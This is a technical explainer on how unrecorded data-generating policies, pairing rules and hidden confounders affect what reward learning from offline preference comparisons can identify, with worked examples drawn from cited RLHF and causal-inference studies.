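# Confounding by unknown data-generating policies in offline preference datasets

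## Preference datasets and the missing record of policies

An offline preference dataset is a stored collection of comparisons. Each entry contains two examples of behaviour, by a robot, a simulated character or a language model, and a label recording which one a person (or another AI model) preferred. Engineers use these datasets to train systems towards goals that are hard to write down as a formula, such as walking naturally or answering helpfully. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. "Offline" means that the learner has only the stored comparisons and cannot try out new behaviour or ask the annotators new questions. Often nobody recorded which agent or model produced the behaviour, or how two particular examples were paired. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from associations, offers a way to work out when that omission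 matters.

A row for a simulated two-legged robot might look like this:

| First segment | Second segment | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds of joint positions and motor commands, in which the robot takes three even steps | Two seconds of the same, in which it lurches forward and falls | (1, 0) |

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected crowdsourced labels for 30 tasks, using (1, 0) when the annotator preferred the first segment, (0, 1) when the annotator preferred the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already used almost the same format, with clips one to two seconds long. For text, each row in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. None of these formats has a field for the person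 or policy that produced the segments or responses.

### From labels to a reward

At each time step $t$, an agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *generating policy* is the agent or model, with its settings, that produced a logged example. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is a logged sequence of states and actions. Annotators often see only a short piece of a trajectory, called a *segment*. A *reward* function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step, and the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, $R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) discounts later rewards when scoring a policy but uses the plain sum when modeling a comparison.

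A language-model response is also a trajectory. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old one with the new token appended, so the environment adds no randomness of its own (*From $r$ to $Q^*$*, 2024). Since annotators usually judge a response as a whole, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) puts the entire reward on the token that ends the response and zero on all the others.

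The usual link between rewards and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference a logistic function of the difference in return:

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(R(\tau) - R(\tau')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal returns give a probability of 50%. An advantage of 1 gives about 73%, and an advantage of 3 about 95%.

Fitting a reward means running this backwards. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same pair and 73 choose the first trajectory. The difference in return that makes those answers most probable is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. Real datasets seldom repeat a pair that often, so analysts fit one function $r_\theta$, typically a neural network, to all the pairs together. They choose its parameters $\theta$ to minimise

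$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(R_\theta(\tau_i^{+}) - R_\theta(\tau_i^{-})\big),$$

where $\tau_i^{+}$ is the preferred member of pair $i$ and $\tau_i^{-}$ the other. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows in his derivation, this is ordinary maximum likelihood: the chosen $\theta$ gives the observed labels the highest probability. Christiano and colleagues add a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people go on making slips even when one clip is plainly better.

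Adding the same constant to both returns changes neither formula, so labels can determine returns only relative to one another. For text, they can do this only among responses to the same prompt. No policy appears in the loss, so the generating policies affect the fit only by determining which pairs are in the sum and how often each kind of pair recurs.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does the same fit without a separate reward model. RLHF normally trains a policy to earn high reward while staying close to a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a coefficient $\beta$ controlling how strongly deviations are penalized. For a reward $r(x,y)$ on response $y$ to prompt $x$, the optimal policy is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging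 shows that the reward equals $\beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term, which depends only on the prompt, cancels. The return in the loss can therefore be replaced with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and the policy $\pi_\theta$ can be trained directly. The standard recipe samples both responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the derivation does not require this, and with public datasets the reference policy and the generating policies are often different models.

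### The pair as a treatment

*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) explains the basic terms using the example of college and earnings. Attending college is the *treatment* and earnings are the *outcome*. Each person has two *potential outcomes*, earnings with college and earnings without, but only one of them happens. Family income may be a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. If it is, simply comparing the earnings of people who attended college with those of people who didn't mixes the effect of family income with that of college.

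*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the potential-outcomes framework to comparisons. The treatment is the pair that an annotator sees, and the outcome is the label. Each annotator has a potential outcome $L(\tau,\tau')$ for every pair they might have seen, but the dataset contains only the label for the pair they did see. The missing labels matter because a newly trained policy will produce behaviour that nobody has compared yet.

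The *propensity* of a pair is the probability with which it entered the dataset. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind would fix its value. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions that together are enough for the average potential label:

- The recorded label is the one that the annotator would give to the pair shown (consistency).
- Which pair an annotator saw is independent of how that annotator would label any pair (unconfoundedness).
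- Every relevant pair had a positive propensity (*overlap*).

Under these conditions, the average label among people who saw a pair equals the average label it would have received if everyone had labeled it. Applying the inverse of $\sigma$ to that average gives the difference in return. The difference can sometimes be identified even when these conditions don't hold.

Overlap is unrealistic for exact pairs of responses, which hardly ever recur in text data, so it has to hold for combinations of features such as length, tone and correctness. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that adjusting for more variables usually makes unconfoundedness more believable but overlap less so. An analyst who compares only pairs with the same policies, annotator type and context may have few pairs left.

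### Four gaps in the record

The complaint that a dataset lacks its policies can cover four separate omissions, and filling one often leaves the others open.

The most obvious missing detail is which policy generated the data. Shin and colleagues allow that their data may come from random behaviour, a variety of policies, or demonstrations of several tasks. Even data from one named system can come from many policies. Christiano and colleagues kept training their agent while people labelled its clips, so the clips come from many successive versions of the agent.

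Methods that reweight data from one policy to stand in for data from another need the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each logged action, which the policy's name does not provide. An analyst who has a model's weights and sampling settings can compute the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but cannot do this for a closed model or a person steering a robot by joystick. Rafailov and colleagues face a version of this problem when the model that generated a public dataset is unavailable, so they train a substitute reference policy on the preferred responses. Because the substitute imitates only those responses, it is a skewed estimate of whatever produced both the preferred and the rejected ones.

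A dataset may also omit information that the policy acted on. A driving log may contain camera frames but not the siren the driver also heard. A language model may have followed developer instructions that the dataset leaves out. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) treats the general case, in which a past agent chose its action using both a recorded context and an unrecorded variable that also affects the reward. Knowing which agent acted would not reveal the value of that variable.

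The *pairing rule*, the procedure that decided which trajectories to compare, is the easiest of the four to overlook because theoretical work tends to assume a harmless one. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, draws both members of each pair independently from a single distribution. Pairing rules are more complicated in practice. The platform of Yuan and colleagues offers random draws, pairs on which reward models disagree, pairs close to the current policy's behaviour, and custom criteria. Disagreement can be measured by the variance of the models' predictions, which is $p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of them favours the first trajectory. This variance runs from zero when the models are unanimous to 0.25 when they split evenly. Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs with the highest variance and excluded every pair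 the annotator marked as impossible to compare.

Some pairing rules use the judgements themselves. In UltraFeedback, a widely used text dataset, an AI model rates the responses to each prompt, and the top-rated response is then paired with a randomly chosen lower-rated one, as Lambert describes. A response that gets the top rating partly because the judge made an error is therefore more likely to enter the dataset, where it is recorded as the preferred response.

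### How a missing policy can mislead

The following diagram shows how these pieces bear on a label. An arrow stands for a direct causal influence.

```
G  generating policies --+
                         +-->  T  pair shown  ---->  L  label
K  pairing rule ---------+     ^                     ^
                               |                     |
                               +---  U  hidden  -----+
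```

The confounder $U$ is any unrecorded information that affects both which pair someone saw and how they labelled it. $G$ and $K$ have arrows only into the pair. Some datasets may need more arrows. In UltraFeedback, for example, the ratings that determine the label also affect which pair is chosen.

**An unrecorded policy does not confound preference labels if the log contains everything about the behaviour that influenced the annotator.** In the robot example, a well-trained policy might have produced the even steps and a half-trained one the fall. The annotator sees only the clips, not the names of the policies, and would have judged the same clips the same way whatever their source. An analyst who has the clips therefore cannot predict the label any better by knowing which policies produced them. But if annotators watched video and the log has only joint angles, a policy that also knocks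 over furniture will receive unfavourable labels for reasons absent from the data.

The most common harm comes from gaps and correlations in the policies' behaviour. If no policy ever produced some kind of behaviour, the labels contain no information about it. If two features always occur together, more labels can't separate their effects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of complete answers, which are rarely brief. What counts as a gap depends on the unit of comparison. Shin and colleagues logged a simulated robot travelling between random points in a maze, and the data contained no full counter-clockwise orbit. They still trained a policy that orbits, because the dataset had enough short segments heading the right way. They also found that, on many standard benchmarks, policies trained with every reward replaced by zero or a constant did about as well as policies trained on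 the true rewards, or better. A good final policy is therefore weak evidence that the labels identified the reward.

Sometimes the label depends on the policy itself, which adds an arrow from $G$ directly to $L$ and makes the policy a confounder. This can happen when annotators judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) argues that a model of such labels needs to include the generating policy. Methods that assume every segment came from the optimal policy wrongly attribute the effects of differences between policies to randomness in the environment. A more extreme case is the preference data for two open language models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. According to Lambert, every preferred response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, so the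 source determines the label.

Hidden shared information, denoted by $U$, can cause confounding even when the policies are fully known. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts and lay users who write their own prompts and then judge the answers. The experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. An analyst who cannot tell the two groups apart will conclude that jargon appeals to users in general, when it appeals only to experts. The bias would be the same even if a single, perfectly documented model had written every response.

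A reward model can mislead even without a confounder if it is *misspecified*, meaning that the true preferences lie outside the family of rewards being fitted. Suppose annotators like a robot best at two metres per second, but the analyst fits a reward that is a straight line in speed. The line will slope upward if the data come from slow policies and downward if they come from fast ones. A mixture will give a slope in between, which depends on the *policy mix*, the share of the data that each policy supplied. This happens even when every label reflects the annotator's true preference and no pairs are missing. An analyst who knows the policy mix can at least see why two such datasets produce contradictory rewards. Without it, the analyst has little basis for choosing between them.

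## What comparisons identify when labels depend only on the trajectories shown

If annotators respond only to the two trajectories they are shown, and the log contains everything they saw, an analyst can recover differences in reward without knowing the policies that generated the trajectories. The pairs in the log determine which differences the analyst can recover.

### Why the policies drop out of the likelihood

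Write $q(\tau,\tau')$ for the propensity of a pair, which is the joint product of the generating policies and the pairing rule. The probability that a pair enters the dataset and that the annotator prefers its first member is

$$q(\tau,\tau') \times \sigma\big(R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big).$$

Taking logarithms and adding up the whole dataset gives

$$\log \text{likelihood}(\theta) = \sum_i \log q(\tau_i,\tau_i') \;+\; \sum_i \log \sigma\big(R_\theta(\tau_i^{+})-R_\theta(\tau_i^{-})\big).$$

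The sum containing $q$ does not depend on $\theta$, so knowing the policies exactly would only add a constant to the log-likelihood and leave the estimate unchanged. The rest of the log-likelihood is the usual loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ with its sign reversed.

This still works if the collection process depends on earlier labels. Christiano and colleagues trained their policies on a reward fitted to the labels so far and picked pairs on which their reward models' predictions disagreed, so the propensity of the 500th pair depended on the 499 labels before it. Those labels are in the dataset, and given them, $q$ still does not contain $\theta$. UltraFeedback is different because the same rating is used to select a pair and to label it. The label therefore no longer follows $\sigma$ given the pair, so the error is in the label term, which the analyst keeps in the likelihood.

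Statisticians call this property ignorability. Donald Rubin proved in 1976 that maximum likelihood estimation does not require a model of how data went missing if two conditions hold, and *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning* (2019) restates them. First, the data must be "missing at random", meaning that the chance of a value being missing may depend on recorded values but not on missing ones. Second, the collection process must share no parameters with the model of interest. In a preference dataset, the missing values are the labels of pairs that nobody compared.

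Seaman, Galati and colleagues (*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, 2013) found that the literature uses the phrase "missing at random" for two different conditions. The weaker one concerns only the pattern of missing data that occurred, while the stronger one covers every pattern that could have occurred. Claiming that an estimate is unbiased requires the stronger condition, because the claim is about all the datasets the process might have produced.

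Suppose engineers trained the generating policies on the true reward, as they can in a simulator. Then $q$ depends on the reward, which violates the condition about shared parameters. If nine in ten logged robots head for the left-hand door, that is some evidence that the left-hand door yields reward. The label likelihood does not use this evidence, but leaving it out does not introduce bias. *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning* describes inference in this case as valid but less efficient, and *What Is a Good Imputation Under MAR Missingness?* (2024) cites a proof by Takai and Kano that the estimate still converges to the truth at the normal rate.

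The reason is visible in the expected loss. Let $p^*$ be the true probability of a preference for a given pair and $p_\theta$ the fitted one. With unlimited data the analyst minimises

$$\sum_{(\tau,\tau')} q(\tau,\tau')\,\Big[-p^*\log p_\theta-(1-p^*)\log(1-p_\theta)\Big].$$

Each bracket is smallest when $p_\theta=p^*$. If some $\theta$ achieves this for every pair, it minimises the sum whatever the weights are, even if they depend on the true reward. If no $\theta$ does, the weights determine how the fit trades off errors across pairs, so the policy mix affects the result. Using the lost evidence would require a model of how the engineers trained the policies, and a wrong model could introduce a bias that ignoring the policies would avoid.

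"No bias" here means that any bias vanishes as the dataset grows. In small samples, estimates from even a correctly specified model are biased, and *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives an explicit formula for the leading term of that bias.

### The same result without a reward model

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reach a similar conclusion by a route that does not require fitting a reward function. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ the two responses, $L$ the recorded label (1 if the annotator prefers $Y$), and $L(x;y,y')$ the potential label for any particular prompt and pair. In symbols, their three conditions are:

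- **Consistency:** $L = L(X;Y,Y')$.
- **Unconfoundedness:** $L(x;y,y')$ is independent of $(X,Y,Y')$, for every $x$, $y$ and $y'$.
- **Positivity (overlap):** $0 < P(X=x, Y=y, Y'=y') < 1$, for every $x$, $y$ and $y'$.

Their Proposition 1 is then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y'].$$

Unconfoundedness means that conditioning on having seen the pair leaves the average unchanged, consistency makes that average the one in the log, and positivity guarantees that there are annotators to average over. Their corollary applies the inverse of $\sigma$, as before, to get the difference in reward:

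$$R(x,y)-R(x,y') = \sigma^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,Y=y,Y'=y']\big).$$

The corollary is easiest to interpret when all annotators share one reward. Suppose half of them value the first response 4 points above the second, and the other half value it 1 point below. The two groups prefer the first response 98% and 27% of the time, which averages to about 63%. The formula converts 63% to a reward difference of about 0.5, but the average difference across annotators is 1.5. The 63% still correctly predicts how often the population will prefer the first response.

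Proposition 1 requires no assumption about the form of the reward, but it does require data on every pair of interest. With the likelihood argument, we can infer preferences for pairs that nobody compared, provided the reward model is correct.

### Chaining comparisons across policies

Suppose trajectories A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. One policy's data compare only A with B, and another's compare only B with C, so A is never compared with C.

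In each dataset the better trajectory wins with probability $\sigma(1)=0.731$. Inverting the sigmoid gives $\log(0.731/0.269)=1$ for A minus B, and the same for B minus C. Adding these gives the correct value of 2 for A minus C. The model predicts that annotators would prefer A to C 88% of the time.

This calculation does not use the policy names, and the policy mix affects only its precision. The A minus C estimate converges to 2 whether the labels are split evenly between the two pairs or nine to one. With 1,000 labels, its standard error is about 0.14 under the even split and about 0.24 under the nine-to-one split.

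Neither dataset compares A with C, which violates positivity, so Proposition 1 does not identify the preference between them. The 88% estimate comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that differences in reward add up. If annotators had a particular reason to dislike A when it is shown next to C, the estimate would be wrong, and the error could not be detected from the two datasets.

### Groups that nobody compared

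Chaining can rank two trajectories only if a series of comparisons connects them. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if the trajectories fall into groups with no comparisons between them, no amount of data within the groups can rank a trajectory in one group against a trajectory in another.

Suppose annotators compare A (reward 2) with B (reward 1), and D (reward 1) with E (reward 0). Adding 10 to the rewards of both D and E changes no label probability, but it makes D look far better than A. Labels comparing B with D would rule out such a shift. A dataset could easily lack such labels if someone paired trajectories only within each of two policies' logs and then merged the logs. If trajectories recur across pairs, the analyst can find the missing comparisons between groups by checking which trajectories were paired,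 even without knowing which policy produced each one.

Text data are always broken up in this way by prompt. This is usually harmless, because a deployed model only has to choose among responses to the prompt it receives. It matters if someone uses the fitted rewards to compare responses to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes this point about domains. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data cannot show whether a particular poem is better than a particular program.

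With finite data, the fit may have no finite answer even when the drawing is connected. If A wins all of its comparisons with B, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their scores grows. In the example above, this happens by chance about 4% of the time with ten comparisons of A and B. A finite answer exists exactly when, for every division of the items into two sets, some item in each set has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, if an arrow runs from the winner of each comparison to the loser, one can follow arrows from any item to any other, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains. Bong and Rinaldo trace the condition to Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957.

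Most robot and language datasets fail this requirement completely if each trajectory counts as a separate item, because trajectories rarely recur. Analysts learn useful rewards from such data only because they fit one reward function to features that many trajectories share.

Li and Xu work out exactly when shared features can replace connections. Suppose the reward is $w_1 \times (\text{stays upright}) + w_2 \times (\text{reaches the goal})$, where each feature is 0 or 1. One group of data compares a robot that does neither with a robot that does both. The other compares a robot that only reaches the goal with one that only stays upright. Nobody compares across the groups. If the labels show that doing both beats doing neither by 3, and that staying upright beats reaching the goal by 1, then

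$$w_1+w_2=3, \qquad w_1-w_2=1,$$

so $w_1=2$ and $w_2=1$. The four robots have rewards of 0, 3, 1 and 2, all on one scale, even though the groups remain disconnected.

The general condition is that the feature differences between compared trajectories span as many independent directions as there are unknown weights. Li and Xu state it in terms of a matrix with one column for each feature and one for each disconnected group. The columns must be linearly independent, as all four are in this example. Real logs often fail this condition because features change together. The condition also assumes that the reward model is correct. If one group of robots has some extra quality that annotators like and the features omit, the shared weights will still put both groups on a single scale, but that scale will be wrong.

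Even connected data identify reward differences only relative to the annotators' noise. Li and Xu note that multiplying all rewards and the noise by the same number leaves the label probabilities unchanged. A fitted reward difference of 2 therefore means 2 units of annotator noise, and more careful annotators with the same tastes would produce larger fitted differences. Rescaling the rewards does not change which policy earns the most reward, but in RLHF it changes how far the trained policy moves from the reference policy, because the optimal policy depends on $r/\beta$.

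### Rewards for individual steps

So far we have treated the return of a whole trajectory as the unknown. Reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for each step, and many different step rewards can add up to the same return. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) catalogue which step rewards are consistent with the same labels.

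They assume a finite environment and let the reward $R(s,a,s')$ depend on the state before a step, the action, and the state after it. They weight a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Their main source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which replaces the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that equals zero at the end of an episode. Consider a robot that goes from the start to a doorway and then to a goal, with rewards of 0 and 1. Ignore discounting and set $\Phi=5$ at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. The rewards become 5 and −4, and the total is still 1. Any path through the doorway gains 5 on entering and loses 5 on leaving. In general the intermediate terms cancel, so the return of a full trajectory changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is its first state.

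**Full trajectories with noisy labels.** If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons of full trajectories determine the reward except for two things (their Theorem 3.9). One is potential shaping in which $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state. The other is the reward on *unreachable* transitions, which no policy could take from a permitted start. In text, where annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, $\Phi$ can also take different values at different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the same ambiguity as an arbitrary function of the prompt added to the reward. The labels also do not determine how a response's reward is divided among its tokens.

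**Segments with noisy labels.** Comparisons of segments remove the shaping ambiguity. A segment that stops in the doorway is worth 0 under the original reward and 5 under the shaped one. Compared with a segment in which the robot stands still for a reward of 0, it would win 50% of the time under the original reward and over 99% under the shaped one. According to Theorem 3.8, comparisons of all possible segments determine the reward of every step that the environment allows. The proof uses a comparison between a single step and a segment of length zero, whose return is zero, so the log-odds give the step's reward. No annotator can watch a clip of length zero, but comparing one step with the same step followed by another would also work. Both comparisons require segments of different lengths.

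**Noiseless labels.** An annotator who never makes a mistake provides less information than one who makes Bradley-Terry mistakes, because the error rate reveals the size of a difference, while perfect labels reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues show that for segments the remaining ambiguity depends on the environment (Theorem 3.10). The scale of the reward is always undetermined, and in the worst case the labels cannot detect any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zeros at zero. In environments between these extremes, ties can reduce the ambiguity. For example, if taking one action is exactly as good as taking another twice, the tie fixes the ratio of their rewards.

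Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons of full trajectories cannot determine a reward function's shaping, its scale, or its values on unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.11). Other ambiguities may remain. If annotators could instead state preferences between gambles over trajectories, only those three ambiguities would be left (Theorem 3.12).

### A free constant per step

In practice, annotators usually compare segments of equal length, which reintroduces an ambiguity that Theorem 3.8 seems to exclude. If a constant $c$ is added to the reward of every step, each segment of $n$ steps gains $c \times n$, so the difference between two segments stays the same and no label probability changes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant can reverse the purpose of a task. For example, if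 an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes to reach a goal, adding 2 to every step makes it gain 1 point per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length, because it then adds the same amount to every policy's return. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length. In their own grid-world experiments with episodes of varying length, the standard model performed extremely poorly until they added a workaround.

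Labels can identify a constant $c$ added to each step's reward if some pairs have segments of unequal length. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used 500 pairs from a driving game in which an episode ends when the vehicle reaches the destination or hits a sheep. In 72 of the pairs, one vehicle takes three actions while the other finishes in fewer. Since finished episodes earn nothing more, a positive $c$ favors the longer segment, and the labels therefore depend on $c$. Language model responses usually differ in length, so a constant reward per token would show up as a preference for longer or shorter answers.

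### Which ambiguities affect the choice of policy

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward it allows leads to the same policy. Potential shaping is harmless in this sense because it lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average of $\Phi$ over the starting states, and so preserves the entire ranking of policies. Preserving the whole ranking is useful because, as Skalse and colleagues note, training algorithms often stop short of the best policy. Noisy comparisons of fully observed trajectories therefore determine the optimal policy even though they do not determine the reward, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states.

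Even noiseless labels can fail to identify the better action when outcomes are random. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that wins $r_{\text{win}}$ or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better only if $r_{\text{win}}$ exceeds 10. A perfect annotator ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether $r_{\text{win}}$ is 9 or 11, so the labels are the same in both cases even though the better action differs.

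| Unlimited labels of this kind | Leave this free | Can it change the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, segments of all lengths | Rewards of impossible steps | No |
| Noisy, full trajectories | Potential shaping, rewards of unreachable steps | No |
| Noisy, segments of one fixed length | At least a constant per step | Yes, if episodes vary in length |
| Noiseless, segments or full trajectories | At least the scale, and in some environments almost everything but the order | Yes, if outcomes are random |
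| Noisy, two groups never compared and no shared reward model | The level of one group relative to the other | Yes, if a policy can choose between them |

Conclusions about the reward hold only for the environment that produced the data. A step that was unreachable in one building may be routine in another, and the data don't constrain its reward. Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger negative result that some other kinds of data, including demonstrations by an optimal agent, can leave the reward practically unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to an action. Trajectory comparisons avoid this second problem because the label depends on the state the agent actually reached.

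### The assumption of unlimited pairs

These theorems about step rewards all assume that every possible pair appears repeatedly. Skalse and colleagues use this assumption to treat each pair's exact preference probability as known. Knox and colleagues include it in their definition of identifiability, which requires every pair of segments of the chosen length to appear infinitely often.

Real datasets fall short in two ways. First, they don't repeat comparisons often enough. In the gambling example, noisy labels distinguish a prize of 9 from a prize of 11 only through annotators' mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would prefer safety to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9, and about once in 60,000 if it were 11. The 10% rate of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assume would hide that difference.

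Coverage is the larger problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses, and a log contains a tiny fraction of them. In the theorems, a step is unreachable only if no policy could ever take it. But a fixed dataset also leaves the reward unconstrained for any step that no generating policy happened to take, unless the reward model ties that step to ones annotators saw.

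## Gaps and correlations in the trajectories that were logged

An analyst can often see that some behaviour is missing from a log, but needs a record of the policies to tell whether that behaviour was rare or impossible under them.

Suppose a log holds 10,000 responses to risky requests, and none of them is a refusal. A model that refuses once in 20,000 responses would produce such a log about 61% of the time, and sampling another 200,000 responses would yield about ten refusals. But the engineers may have used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step and so gives many responses a probability of exactly zero. If it discarded the tokens that open a refusal, further sampling would never produce one. The logs would look the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires access to the model and its settings.

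### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that gaps in the logged trajectories can badly harm reward learning even when every label is correct. They used three simulated tasks: an arm reaching for a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task they trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random on between 0% and 100% of its steps. This gave them 324 trajectories of varying quality. They labelled all 52,326 pairs of trajectories using the true reward, fitted a reward to the labels, and trained a new policy on the fitted reward.

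| Task | Accuracy of fitted reward on new pairs | Success of policy trained on fitted reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the fitted reward scored the failing policy above the successful one, so the reinforcement learning step did not cause the failure. The accuracy figures look good because the test pairs came from the same noisy experts as the training pairs. All 52,326 comparisons involve the same 324 trajectories, so they provide less information than that many independent comparisons would.

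In a one-dimensional version of the feeding robot's task, $d$ is the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind the head. The true reward includes a penalty for distance, $-|d|$. In front of the face, $-|d|$ equals $d$, so a reward that uses $d$ instead fits those trajectories perfectly. Ten centimetres behind the head, however, the true term is −10 and the fitted one is +10. Nearly all the logged trajectories approached from the front, so the labels contained almost no evidence against the wrong formula, and the trained robot pushed the spoon towards the head and past it.

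The failure occurred even though the researchers knew exactly which policies had generated these data. A record of the policies can help an analyst guess where the gaps are, but someone still has to fill them.

Increasing the data from the same policies from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% at feeding, but only from 4% to 10% at reaching and from 0% to 1% at scratching. Removing irrelevant inputs helped the reaching arm, which had learned to spin because speed and reward were slightly correlated in the log. It did not help with feeding, where the true reward depends on the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. A penalty for straying from the logged behaviour made the results worse. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not reliably predict the quality of the resulting policy. In experiments with noisy labels, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to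 worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Gaps in the log only partly explain the poor results. In one experiment, Tien and colleagues repeatedly added labelled trajectories from the latest policy, which should have supplied the missing behaviour, but the policy was still poor after 50 rounds. Scratching improved sharply once they gave the reward model an explicit input for whether a scratch had happened. The other inputs already contained that information, so the network had failed to learn a complicated rule from data that were in principle sufficient.

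### Features that rise and fall together

A log can include every kind of behaviour and still make two features hard to separate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this using UltraFeedback, whose responses have scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They labelled pairs using a reward with a weight of 1/4 on truthfulness and 3/4 on instruction-following. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, varying how strongly a response's advantage in truthfulness correlated with its advantage in instruction-following. The reward model received a language model's numerical summaries of the text as input, not the scores.

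They tested each fitted reward on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where the scores conflict, so that one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. The second column below is calculated from their formula for normally distributed scores, $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation.

| Correlation in training | Approximate share of training pairs in conflict | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
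|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Only the conflicting pairs show how much each feature matters, because a response that is better on both counts wins whatever the weights are. Conflicting pairs are also inherently harder, since the advantages partly cancel. This probably explains why accuracy falls by almost five points even with no correlation in training. Correlation accounts for the further drop from 64.5% to 57.8%. An analyst who tested only on familiar pairs would see accuracy fall by less than two points. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so real datasets are well within the range where this matters.

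Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this as a statistical problem rather than a failure of identification, since every training set contains some conflicting pairs and unlimited data would determine the weights. Correlation can still greatly increase the amount of data needed. In ordinary linear regression with two equally variable features whose correlation is $\rho$, the number of observations needed for a given precision grows as $1/(1-\rho^2)$, so a correlation of 0.9 requires about five times as many observations as zero correlation, and 0.99 requires about fifty times as many.

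The policy mix and the pairing rule can create such correlations on their own. Suppose a strong model averages 4 on both scores and a weak model averages 2. Within each model, the two scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If both responses in every pair come from the same model, the differences in the two scores are uncorrelated. If the pairs are random draws from an even mix of the models, the correlation is 0.5. If every pair sets the strong model against the weak one, in random order, the correlation rises to 0.67. An analyst who knows which model wrote each response can remove this correlation by using only the same-model pairs. Without those labels, the analyst would have to measure every feature that matters and search for pairs in which those features conflict.

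### When the generator predicts the label

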